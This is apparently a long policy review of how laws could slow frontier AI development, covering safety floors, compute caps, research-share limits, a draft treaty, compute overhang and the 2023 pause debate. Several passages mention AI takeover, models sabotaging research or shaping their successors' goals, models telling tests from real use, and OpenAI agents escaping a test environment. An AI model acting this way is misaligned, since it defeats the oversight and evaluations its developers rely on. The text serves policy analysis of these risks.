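Gan's result depends on where the extra safety compute comes from. Developers in the model earn nothing from serving customers, so they take all of it from customers and none from research. At a safety share of 25 percent, they stop serving customers entirely. No real company could do that for long, because it needs revenue and investors. Since these developers gain nothing from customer compute, they would also move it to safety research voluntarily if Gan let them choose, so the model has to fix the safety share.

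If companies protected their revenue instead, a floor would cut into capability research. Suppose developers kept 45 percent of their compute for customers and raised safety research to 25 percent. Capability research would fall to 30 percent, and by Gan's formulas the takeoff period would last 21 months instead of 18. The chance of catastrophe would be about 36 percent, compared with 53.6 percent when the compute for safety comes out of the customers' share. So a floor can slow the race, by just three months in this case, but only if companies don't buy more chips to make up the difference.

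In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan asks whether a regulator should prefer to take compute from customers or from research. Taking it from customers reduces their service somewhat but doesn't change when each capability arrives. Taking it from research delays better models and gives safety knowledge more time to build up. Taking it from customers causes the smaller loss if, once the takeoff period ends, they can use most of the chips that research no longer needs.

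The regulator in that paper lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent by sacrificing a limited amount of customer service and concentrating safety work early, without changing capability research. Cutting capability research as well lowers the chance by less than one more percentage point. That is good news for safety floors, but it depends on capability research staying at or below its original share, which a floor alone can't guarantee. In the companion paper, the share never rises above that level because the regulator sets it, but developers raise it when they choose it themselves.

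Gan's model also leaves out legal liability. If courts made developers pay for harm to others, developers would take into account more of the danger they create. This works for accidents that a company can afford to compensate, but not for a catastrophe that destroys every company in the industry, because none would be left to pay.

### Does the market reward safety?

Customers sometimes pay for safety, which would reduce the need for a floor. But *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) reports that when Ford offered seat belts for an extra $9 in 1956 and promoted them heavily, it gained no advantage over its competitors.

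AI companies also sell to other businesses, which have reputations to protect. A travel agency whose chatbot gives customers bad legal advice will want a more reliable model and may pay extra for one. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells to several competing businesses. In the model, competition leads these businesses to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profits. The provider may invest too little, because each business negotiates its own fee and the provider captures only part of the value its safety work creates for all of them.

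In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety level for either the provider or its customers raises total investment if it is higher than the level the market delivers on its own. Strict minimums reduce profits, which may slow the adoption of AI or drive the provider out of business. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and covers everyday errors such as toxic language and bad advice, not catastrophes.

A floor's effect also depends on who has to meet it. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer that builds a general AI system and a specialist company that adapts it, for example for medicine. If a weak floor applies only to the specialist, the developer can spend less on safety because the specialist has to make up the shortfall. The finished product can then be less safe than it would have been without the law. Floors on both companies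 avoid this, and both can end up better off because each can count on the other to meet its floor.

Tsoy finds no such backfiring and attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler treatment of costs and lack of direct competition among the specialists. Both models support setting a safety floor for the company that trains the AI model, as laws on frontier developers do. Neither includes rival AI developers racing each other, so they are relevant to skimping on safety but not to the reward for speed.

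### When a floor does reduce the reward for speed

A test that takes every developer the same time doesn't reduce the reward for speed. In Gan's contest model, a company's chance of winning depends only on how far ahead of its rivals it is. If the law makes everyone test for six weeks, a company that was three months ahead is still three months ahead afterward. The reward falls only if the rule shrinks the lead, for instance by requiring longer tests after a larger jump in capability. If a head start counted for half as much, the chance of catastrophe in the model would fall to 49 percent, a larger improvement than raising safety research to a quarter of all compute would bring.

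Even a disclosure duty could help if it lets companies see each other's progress. In the example from Fudenberg and Koh, hiding a new model for six months gave a firm a three-month lead. If the law required companies to report internal models within a month, the lead would shrink to two weeks, and restraint would be easier to sustain. Publishing a safety policy wouldn't help in this way, because rivals still wouldn't know how capable the company's unreleased models are.

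Gan considers a much stronger duty, under which every developer immediately publishes everything it learns about building more capable models. Existing audits and safety reports reveal much less. Under that duty, nobody could get ahead, and developers would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. In practice, companies would publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals would benefit from whatever the companies published.

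An expensive floor might also slow the race by reducing the number of developers. If Tsoy is right that strict rules can drive a provider out, some companies might give up on building the most advanced models. In Gan's model, going from three developers to two lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53 percent, about as much as a 25 percent safety share does with all three still racing. The work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also favors consolidation in some circumstances. However, few legislators would defend a safety law on the grounds that it bankrupts companies, and the remaining developers would face less competition in everything else they sell.

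A safety floor set higher than any company can meet at its current speed also limits pace, even if the law contains no rule about speed.

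## How would a limit on pace work?

A law can also restrict speed directly. To build a stronger model, a frontier developer needs chips for a large training run, experiments that find better methods, and, increasingly, its existing models to do the research. Legislators could cap the size of the training run, limit the chips available for experiments, or bar developers from using their newest models for research. They could instead remove the reward for finishing first.

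### Capping the training run

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the strictest detailed proposal, a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The paper comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to prevent superintelligence (AI far smarter than people at every cognitive task) until someone can build it safely.

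The treaty would bind governments, and each government would have to stop every company and person in its territory from breaking the limits. A council would run the agreement by consensus, with the United States and China as its first members. Countries that did not join could not buy AI chips from members. Scher and colleagues want nearly every country to join because a partial halt would gain little time. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if only the United States stopped, and that the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years if only the United States and China stopped.

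The limits depend on how many arithmetic operations a training run uses:

- Below 10²² operations, anyone may train a model without asking.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer needs approval in advance and may use only training methods on an approved list.
- Above 10²⁴, training is illegal.
- Nobody may spend more than 10²³ operations on further training of a model that existed before the treaty.

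The last limit covers the 50 to 100 models that had already passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of them, so governments can't recall them, but governments can limit how much people improve them.

The main limit, 10²⁴ operations, was low even when the group proposed it. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴, and a run of 10²⁷ would be a thousand times over the limit. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they use computation as a proxy and leave a wide margin. The lowest threshold, 10²² operations, is high enough to exclude hobbyists. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴.

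A cap on computation weakens as methods improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, after three years, a training run of 10²⁴ operations could produce a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁵ at the start. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

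For this reason the draft also restricts research on better methods for training general-purpose models, ways of spreading a training run across unmonitored sites, and more efficient AI chips. A technical body would ban some of this work and monitor the rest, and could extend the limits to other approaches to AI. Members could not fund, teach or publish the banned research. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but see no way to stop capabilities from advancing without them.

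Under the halt, companies could still sell access to existing models, and chip factories could still supply member countries under supervision. Research on medicine, materials or robots for specific tasks could continue, and the technical body could approve runs above the cap for uses it judged safe, such as self-driving cars. The halt would have no fixed end. Among the conditions for lifting it, the group suggests a years-long record of success in alignment research, which it expects might take decades.

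One assumption behind the draft is already out of date. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up AI research much. Less than a year later, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the company's code. The group argues that if models can substantially automate AI development, governments must control how people use them as well as how companies train them. The research ban would make it illegal to use such models to develop better training methods, but inspectors would find that work harder to detect than a large training run.

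OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed capping the result of training instead of its size. The measure would be *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options. Lower is better. Developers would agree not to go below a common limit until they reach a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Unlike a compute cap, this would restrict a company that trains a better model on the same number of chips.

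In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider a simple perplexity limit useful but weaker than other limits. Companies measure perplexity in ways that are hard to compare, and the limit misses gains from the later stages of training. Companies could also game it, for example by training a very capable model to avoid the letter Z so that it scores badly on any ordinary text containing one.

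### Limiting what companies do with their chips

The AI Futures Project wants to limit how developers use their chips. Its August 2026 proposals cover US companies and would start with the simplest rule, a temporary pause on improving models.

A regulator could impose the pause by requiring companies to use all of their compute to serve outside customers. This would leave no chips for training runs, experiments, or AI agents that work on research, and a company with too few customers would have to let its remaining chips sit idle. The group thinks the government could impose a pause this way with almost no preparation, because the regulator would never have to decide what counts as capability research.

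A 100 percent rule is simple, but it also stops safety research that needs chips. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* describes a variant in which developers move the chips from capability research to safety research. That would make better use of the time, but the regulator would again have to tell the two kinds of research apart. A pause also does nothing about the danger from models already in use.

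In August the group called the pause a stopgap, and its members disagreed about whether aggressive limits should begin at once. Its position has since hardened. On December 1, Lifland (2026) argued in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* for pausing AI research as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate an international slowdown.

The next option lets training resume on a small scale, but requires companies to use at least 70 percent of their computing for customers and at least 25 percent for published safety research. The publication requirement removes the need to judge whether each project is safety research, because a company that used the 25 percent for capability research would pay for all the computing and then share the results with every competitor.

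However, too much openness could make the safety research worse, because a company won't test its best unreleased methods if it has to publish them. The group therefore suggests starting at about 5 percent, which is low enough to do little harm if companies spend it all on capabilities. Auditors could approve redactions, and the minimum would rise once the arrangement worked. Companies would also have to agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from outsiders. Otherwise an outside "customer" could do part of a developer's research and send back the results.

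Some safety research also makes models more capable. The group assumes in its modeling that this adds as much progress as another 5 percent of compute, so capabilities advance as if companies spent 10 percent of their compute on them. Takeoff then takes longer, but companies spend most of the extra time with fairly weak models. The group considers this a serious flaw because it expects the greatest danger near the end of takeoff, when more capable AI could also help most with safety.

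Gan's formulas give a rough estimate of the effect. With an effective research share of 10 percent and a safety share of 25 percent, the takeoff period lasts about 28 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 19 percent. If safety research added nothing to capabilities, the figures would be 33 months and 12 percent. A 25 percent safety share alone leaves the chance at 53.6 percent.

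*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a November proposal from the same group, would require less. In its example, a developer cuts capability research from 64 to 19 percent of its compute and raises the share used to serve customers from 19 to 51 percent. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up something more durable.

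### Keeping the newest models out of research

The AI Futures Project's third option allows only models at least nine months old to help with AI research, with no limit on compute. The rule has little effect when progress is slow, because a nine-month-old model is then almost as good as the newest one, but a large effect when progress is fast. On Gan's full-speed path, capability rises from 0 to 100 percent over 18 months. In month 9, the newest model is at about 18 percent and a nine-month-old model is at 0. In month 18, the newest model is at 100 percent and a nine-month-old model is at about 18. The rule would slow this path, so the real gap would be smaller, but it would still be widest when development was fastest.

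The group's modeling supports the same conclusion. Compared with the compute minimums, the age rule allows faster progress at low levels of capability and slower progress at high ones. It also delays the point at which a model can sabotage research or shape its successor's goals to match its own. The public would probably get each model before its developer could use it for research, which would give outsiders time to find problems. The rule might even appeal to people who doubt that AI can rapidly improve itself, because it would have little downside if they were right.

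Auditors would have to decide whether a given use of a model counts as AI research. Like a compute share, the rule would also depend on verified reports of how companies use their chips. According to Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, nearly every limit on what goes into AI research depends on such reports. Without them, a company could run its newest model on chips that nobody is monitoring.

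Any of these limits could take effect only after a trigger is met. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes acting only if automated AI research crosses a risk threshold. Policymakers would then reward companies for moving computing power and staff from the risky work to serving customers, building new applications, or doing research that makes automation safer.

### One research share for every developer

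Gan works out how slow developers would want to go if one research share bound them all for the whole takeoff period.

A common rule removes the reward for speed because the prize depends only on who is ahead. If one of three equally matched developers arrives a year later than the others, its chance of winning the prize drops from 33 to about 17 percent, but if all three arrive a year later, each keeps its 33 percent chance. A developer that slows down under a common rule therefore loses only the value of earning its profits sooner.

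The rule also makes the developers take the full danger into account, because all three slow down together. With both changes, waiting is worthwhile for much longer.

For a common research share x, the length of the takeoff period in months is

T = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × √(0.5/x)).

The formula uses a square root because doubling research compute makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast. It uses a logarithm because the number of chips doubles every six months, so a developer that starts slowly has far more computing power later. Halving the research share from 50 to 25 percent therefore adds only about four months. The table applies the formula to several common shares, with Gan's figures for the risk.

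| Research share for every developer | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (the race) | 18 months | 75% |
| 10% | 28 months | 52% |
| 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| 5% | 33 months | 40% |
| 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The last row is the share that maximizes the developers' joint profits. It is less close to a ban than it looks, because after 69 months each developer has about 2,900 times as many chips as at the start, and 0.06 percent of them is more computing power than the developer's entire original stock.

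A country may be unwilling to wait that long if it fears that a foreign rival will overtake its companies. If the rule can delay arrival by at most 12 months, the best common share is 7.7 percent. The takeoff period then lasts 30 months and the chance of catastrophe is 47 percent, so a year's delay reduces the risk by less than half as much as the 69-month rule does.

Keeping the same split of compute throughout is a poor way to use a year, however. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* tests a different schedule with the same 12-month limit. The developer first puts all its compute into safety research for a year. By then it has four times as many chips, so it can follow the original 18-month path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and it puts the rest into safety. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8 percent, even if safety research is only about 70 percent as productive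 as Gan otherwise assumes. But customers would get no service for the first two years, and few companies could survive that without public money.

These results all depend on how much people learn during a delay. Gan fitted the model so that a year's pause at the start, with safety research continuing, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. Gan took the 40 percent from the AI Futures Project, which had offered it as an illustrative estimate for a strict regime of risk assessments, not for a pause. If people learned nothing from safety research, slowing down would only add months of exposure to dangerous models, and even a common rule would not slow the developers.

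Other changes matter less. If racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 percent, the preferred common share rises to 0.72 percent, which the formula converts to about 48 months. If a full-speed takeoff takes 36 months instead of 18, the best rule with a 12-month limit still leaves a 43 percent chance of catastrophe.

Developers wouldn't keep to the common share voluntarily, because each one would gain by speeding up while the others waited. The common share also reflects only the developers' interests, not the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else or the benefits customers lose by waiting, so legislators might prefer a slower or a faster pace.

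### Publishing everything

The duty to publish every capability finding immediately, which Gan also models, sets no speed at all.

If one developer doubled its research under this rule, its discoveries would move its rivals forward as much as itself, so they would all arrive together and each would still have an equal chance at the prize. The extra research would also bring more dangerous models to every developer at once, so the developer that did it would face all the added danger, whereas before it counted only a third. With both incentives to race gone, the developers choose the same 0.06 percent that they would have set together.

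Real companies would publish late or keep their best methods private, and either would restore part of the reward for speed. In Gan's model, each month of head start raises a developer's odds of beating a rival by about 8 percent, so a six-month lead would raise them by more than half. The model includes only domestic companies, so it can't show whether domestic publication would help a foreign rival catch up.

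The AI Futures Project favors publishing all AI research under an international agreement. Under a purely domestic law, it would limit the publishing requirement to safety research because of foreign rivals. Gan's result also assumes that every developer has the same chips. If one company could use a published method on ten times as many chips as its rivals, it would still have an advantage.

### What companies could still do at a slower speed

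None of these rules requires a company to be careful. A developer limited to 5 percent of its chips for capability research can still cut a month of testing to release its model that much earlier. It can meet the 25 percent minimum by publishing good safety research while guarding its own models badly. Publishing every capability finding could make carelessness more dangerous, since the least careful developer would get the same methods as the others.

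A compute cap might even encourage companies to skimp on safety. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams cut safety more when their capabilities are closer together, and a cap that holds every company to the same size of training run would probably narrow those differences. When two teams in the model are bitter enemies, halving the range of capabilities lowers each team's safety level from 0.5 to 0.25 and raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 75 percent. The model has no timeline, so it doesn't account for what people might learn from going slower.

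The designs also differ in how much competition they remove. A limit on the research share still lets a company do more research by buying more chips. A company with twice as many chips as its rivals could advance about 1.4 times as fast at the same share, so companies could compete by building data centers instead. Gan's model leaves this out because every developer's stock of chips in it grows at the same fixed rate. The draft treaty's cap on operations would prevent this kind of competition, and its research ban is meant to stop companies from competing through better methods instead.

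Under the model-age rule, a company still benefits from being ahead of its rivals. If it is three months ahead, its nine-month-old models are also three months ahead of theirs, so it still has a reason to move as many chips as possible into research. The rule slows the whole field most when progress is fastest, but each company still wants to go as fast as the rule allows.

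## Could slowing development make the danger worse?

A limit on pace gives people more time to learn to control AI, but meanwhile chips and untried ideas accumulate, and people keep dying of diseases that better AI might cure. Critics argue that a badly designed limit could do more harm than an unrestricted race.

### Chips and ideas that pile up

An *overhang* is a stock of unused chips, data or ideas that builds up during a slowdown and allows a sudden jump when the slowdown ends. Suppose a law stops capability research for a year while companies keep buying chips. On Gan's assumptions, each developer ends the year with four times as many chips. If it then resumes using half of them for capability research, the takeoff period lasts about 11 months instead of 18. The year's pause delays the end of takeoff by only five months, and researchers have seven fewer months to study stronger models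 as they appear.

Gan's assumption that a year's pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent holds only if the stock of chips doesn't grow. If the stock keeps doubling every six months, Gan's formulas give a chance of about 52 percent with the pause, so this overhang removes about a third of the pause's benefit. The loss could be larger, because Gan assumes that a month of safety research is as useful before takeoff as during it, when researchers would have stronger models to study.

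The problem grows the longer the limit lasts. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group warns that unused compute, which it calls "dry tinder", could make takeoff very fast if such an agreement collapsed. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* quantifies this risk. Under the plan, the world's compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and a further 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have lasted a year would therefore take about two weeks if the deal failed in 2033, and less than a day if it failed in 2040.

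Algorithms also accumulate. Under the plan, companies publish new methods and an international body bans the most dangerous ones, so a country that broke the deal could use all the banned methods at once. Each side knows this, which gives it a reason to break the deal first. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) finds the same effect over shorter periods. In its model, a country six months behind a paused leader needs 12 months to catch up if it starts cheating immediately, 8.6 months if it starts after a year, and 5.7 months if it starts after two.

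The AI Futures Project proposes a remedy called *mutually assured compute destruction*. Its head, Daniel Kokotajlo, said in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that if the deal broke down, countries should destroy the data centers they had built since signing it. They would then resume racing from roughly where they had stopped. To make this possible, the United States would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would also stop working without regular messages from the rival country.

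Forethought doubts that governments would go through with it. To prevent a quick rebuild, they would also have to destroy chip factories and robot-run industry, which by then would be most of the economy. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which works when nobody strikes, this scheme requires leaders to strike and accept the same losses at home. Detecting a violation might take days, and by then the explosion could be over.

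Forethought therefore leans toward halting the construction of chips and data centers and letting capabilities rise slowly through better algorithms. If this approach proved unsafe, countries could add chips later, but they would be reluctant to destroy chips they already had. However, developers might come to rely on smaller models whose reasoning people cannot read.

How much the overhang matters also depends on how dangerous development would be without a limit. Forethought notes that a faster intelligence explosion adds little risk if the default path is 99 percent likely to end in extinction. If the default risk is 10 percent, and a shortage of compute would have prevented an intelligence explosion, the overhang could cause one.

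The AI Futures Project worries less about overhang from domestic limits, which it expects to gain only about a year. A regulator can also avoid the jump in capabilities by lifting the limit gradually.

### More months with dangerous models

Slowing development also exposes people for longer to the dangerous models already in use. In Gan's model, each extra month of safety learning lowers all future danger by about 8 percent, which may or may not outweigh the extra exposure. The table applies Gan's formulas to a one-month pause at three points on the full-speed path, ignoring chip growth during the pause. The figures are percentage points of cumulative hazard.

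| When the pause begins | Danger added by models in use | Later danger removed by safety learning |
|---|---|---|
| Start of takeoff | 0.2 | 11.4 |
| Halfway in capability (month 15) | 5.1 | 8.6 |
| Three quarters of the way (month 17) | 17.6 | 5.4 |

An early pause removes far more danger than it adds, but a pause after about month 16 increases the danger overall. If nobody learned anything from safety research, the last column would contain only zeros and every month of delay would add danger.

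The bad result for late pauses assumes, among other things, that the newest models stay in use during the pause. A conditional halt that also required the company to withdraw a dangerous model would remove much of the exposure. The AI Futures Project recommends withdrawal when a company catches one of its models working against it, but the group's own stopgap pause would keep existing models serving customers.

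The other assumption is that safety research proceeds at a constant speed. The AI Futures Project expects more capable AI to speed that research up near the end of takeoff. In the last row of the table, safety learning would have to be more than three times as fast for the pause to break even, and nobody has measured how fast it would be.

Very short takeoffs increase the exposure because they concentrate the same danger in fewer months. Gan calculates that for developers at a 50 percent research share, with an 18-month takeoff, a month's delay removes 10.8 points of hazard through learning and adds 2.6 through exposure. With a 9-month takeoff, it removes 11.0 and adds 6.4.

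If takeoff takes less than about 13 months, the model's main calibration fails, because racing developers no longer settle on a 50 percent research share, no matter how decisive Gan makes the contest. That undermines the model's account of why companies race, but it doesn't reverse the case for slowing down. With a 9-month takeoff and the contest as decisive as before, the modeled probability of catastrophe is 77 percent if developers race and about 10 percent if they all adopt the best common research share.

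### Research outside the limit

A law can cap training runs without stopping people from finding better ways to train. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 methods used in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models of their time. Researchers could have developed half of them with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or with only eight H100 chips. A quarter of the methods needed almost no compute to develop, mainly because they perform the same calculations more efficiently. The experiments behind the transformer ran on one machine with eight chips older than the H100.

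Strict caps might even speed up this kind of research. Barnett suggests that researchers short of chips would look for methods that need less compute, and those methods would be especially useful to small projects that regulators can't see.

Barnett counted only experiments described in the original papers, which leaves out failed attempts and many large-scale tests. The compute researchers use to develop a method is also growing about 2.5 times a year, excluding methods that need almost none. If that continues, the median in 2028 will be about 10²⁴ operations, the draft treaty's cap on a single training run. Caps could then slow this research more than they would have in the past.

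Even so, better methods would let increasingly capable models fit under the same cap. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, used small language models to test improvements that work at any scale, and found that a combination of them was worth up to 3.5 times as much compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 10²⁷ operations today would then fit under a cap of 10²⁴ in about six years at the slowest rate, and in less than two at the fastest.

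Displacement mostly makes a limit less effective. It increases the danger only if the work that continues elsewhere is less careful than the work the law stopped. Barnett concludes that compute caps need other rules alongside them, which could include a cap on the research share or the draft treaty's research ban.

### What people lose by waiting

About 170,000 people die every day, and AI might eventually prevent many of those deaths. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Suppose the average person has 40 years left to live, but would have 1,400 if medicine could keep everyone's death rate as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. Launching superintelligence at once would then raise life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97 percent. If success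 added only 20 years of life, the threshold would be 33 percent.

That calculation compares launching now with never launching, while most limits on pace only delay. Someone with 40 years left has roughly a 2.5 percent chance of dying in any given year, so in Bostrom's model, waiting another year is worthwhile if it improves the odds of surviving AI by more than about a fortieth. On Gan's figures, a year's pause raises those odds from 25 to 48 percent, even with an overhang, which is well above that threshold.

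In Bostrom's tables, the best choice is usually to launch at once when the initial risk is low and to wait less than ten years when it is higher. Very fast or very slow safety progress favors an early launch, because the risk either soon falls enough or falls too slowly for waiting to help much. Bostrom often favors moving quickly to powerful AI and then pausing briefly before fully deploying it, but warns that "poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good".

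These results are based only on the interests of people alive today. Bostrom notes that counting future generations can justify much longer delays, because they would lose everything if humanity went extinct but little from a wait of a few decades.

Delay also postpones any help AI could give against other dangers. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander lists nuclear war and engineered pandemics among them. Alexander thinks a delay of decades at most is justified, because these risks keep growing while safety research makes AI less dangerous.

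Supporters of a limit reply that slower development would still bring large benefits. Kokotajlo expects even today's models to change society over 20 years as much as the internet did. Alexander suggests that the plan could deliver a cure for cancer by 2035, but that estimate depends on the AI Futures Project's forecasts of extremely fast growth. How much benefit is lost also depends on the rule. If companies had to use 70 percent of their compute for customers, they would keep selling AI to hospitals and drug companies, though the models would improve more slowly.

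### The power to stop a company

Officials who can stop a company's research can also use that power to punish critics and reward friends. The AI Futures Project thinks the risk depends on how much judgment the rule requires. A compute cap gives every company the same number, so favoritism is easy to see. If outside assessors estimate how dangerous each company is, nobody can prove that a hostile estimate was biased. Companies would also press the assessors for lenient estimates. The group still considers a ceiling on estimated risk the best rule in principle, because it can reward a company for being safer as well as for going slower.

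A conditional halt falls between the two. Legislators can define the danger sign fairly precisely, but someone still has to decide when the company has fixed the problem. Even a uniform pause favors whichever company has the best model on the day it starts.

Doing nothing can concentrate power too. Kokotajlo fears that a race would leave a few chief executives, or one president, in control of armies of AI systems. The AI Futures Project's plan would let other companies and countries catch up, but it would also give governments more control over where chips go and how companies use them.

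### The 2023 pause debate

Most of these objections appeared in a 2023 debate that Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism organized after the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause. In *Pause For Thought*, his summary on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander writes that all the participants considered AI dangerous, but the organizers couldn't find anyone to defend the six-month version. Some wanted a pause just before AI became dangerous, so that researchers could study the strongest safe models. Others wanted a complete stop, a pause until governments had set up a regulator, or no pause at all.

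Nora Belrose made the broadest case against a pause, predicting that:

- illegal labs would train models on chips in other countries
- careless researchers would go to work for labs abroad
- companies would find loopholes in the legal definition of a frontier model
- cheaper chips would make the rules ever harder to enforce
- political pressure would end the pause suddenly, causing a jump in capabilities

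Matthew Barnett (not the researcher who studied the 36 methods) feared that a temporary pause would become permanent. Quintin Pope opposed rules that would concentrate AI in a few large companies. David Manheim answered the pessimists by pointing to successful bans on ozone-destroying chemicals and human cloning.

No major government has imposed a pause since then, so most of Belrose's predictions remain untested, but later events bear on the assumptions behind them.

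The warnings about better algorithms have held up well. DeepSeek-V3 used less than a third of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4o. A ban on models that used more compute than GPT-4, the kind of rule people discussed in 2023, would probably have allowed DeepSeek-V3.

The warning about cheap hardware has not come true so far, because advanced AI still depends on giant data centers. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing AI chips. In 2023, Alexander expected that a long ban would eventually have to cover laptops. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, from July 2026, describes a narrower requirement, in which governments might have to ration or redesign consumer chips if production approached about twice its current level.

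Recent history partly supports the doubters on treaties. Treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended its participation in the last one in 2023, and it expired in 2026.

Belrose also took the good behavior of language models as a sign that alignment was going well, but critics replied that a model might behave well only when observed. Since then, Bengio and colleagues have found that more models can tell tests from real use, and OpenAI's agents have escaped a test environment. Both make good behavior in tests less reassuring, though neither proves that models have hidden goals. The escape also supports the argument for studying advanced models before pausing, since less capable agents might never have revealed the problem.

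### Objections that also apply to strict safety floors

A company that cannot yet meet a strict safety floor has to wait, and it can keep buying chips in the meantime. Its customers wait for better products, much as patients wait while the US Food and Drug Administration reviews new medicines. Strict floors can therefore create an overhang and postpone benefits, as limits on pace do. A disclosure duty causes neither problem, because the company doesn't have to wait.

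Displacement affects any safety floor that covers only models above a compute threshold. As training becomes more efficient, dangerous models will fall below the threshold unless legislators keep lowering it. A floor that relies on assessors' judgment also gives officials more room to abuse their power than a fixed compute cap does.

Safety floors can reduce the danger from models people already use by requiring companies to guard, repair or withdraw them. A pause alone would prolong that danger.

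## When does a safety rule become a limit on pace?

How long a safety floor makes a company wait depends partly on how far the standard lies above what companies already do. It also depends on when in development the standard applies, because a company that needs permission to train a model has to stop much earlier than one that needs permission only to sell it.

At least 12 companies have already published frameworks for managing the risks of advanced models, so a law that only required such a framework would change little for them. If a law required proof that a model will never deceive its developers, all of them would have to stop, because nobody knows how to prove that.

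Some ordinary-looking requirements come close to the second case. RAND, a research organization, sorts protection against the theft of AI models into five levels. Belfield (2025) noted in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that in September 2024 no company had reached the third level, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. A law requiring the fifth level at that time, which should stop the most capable governments, would have halted frontier training until companies rebuilt their security.

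A standard can also become easier or harder to meet while the wording of the law stays the same. If a standard stops every company this year, better testing and security may let them all meet it in three years. But it is harder to show that a stronger model is safe, so a standard that every company meets today may be out of reach for the next model.

A floor can slow development by using up chips, by demanding proof in advance, or by halting work after a warning sign.

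### Using up the chips

A law that reserves a share s of a developer's computing power for safety research leaves at most 1 − s for capability research. The table applies Gan's formula for the length of the takeoff period to several values of s. It covers a developer that stops serving customers and one that keeps 45 percent of its chips for them, as Gan's developers do at the start.

| Safety share required | Most research possible without customers | Takeoff period | Most research possible with 45% for customers | Takeoff period |
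|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 15 months | 50% | 18 months |
| 25% | 75% | 16 months | 30% | 21 months |
| 50% | 50% | 18 months | 5% | 33 months |
| 75% | 25% | 22 months | impossible | – |

Under a 25 percent safety floor, five times the share that Gan assumes, a developer that gave up its customers could still finish takeoff two months sooner than before. Only a floor above 50 percent would slow such a developer below its original speed. A much lower floor would slow a company that needs its customers' money. With half its chips reserved for safety, that company would have 5 percent left for capability research, the same share as under the customer and safety minimums that the AI Futures Project proposes. The group notes that a high enough safety minimum could limit the pace of frontier development without any customer minimum.

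Either way, the floor works only if the reserved chips really go to safety research.

### Demanding proof first

A law can forbid a company from training, using or releasing a model until a regulator accepts its *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a standard definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Safety cases first became a formal requirement in Britain, and nuclear operators, carmakers and managers of high-rise buildings now write them.

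An audit rule usually lets a company go ahead unless someone finds a problem, but a safety-case rule makes it wait until it has convinced someone that there isn't one. The second rule therefore delays the company when nobody knows whether there is a problem.

Belfield describes how governments could regulate large training runs in steps. Companies would first notify the government of these runs, and later submit a safety case before each one. Eventually regulators might have to approve each run, as they already approve rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. If they weren't satisfied that the risk was low enough, the run would not happen. Governments could enforce this by letting only companies that comply accumulate large numbers of advanced chips.

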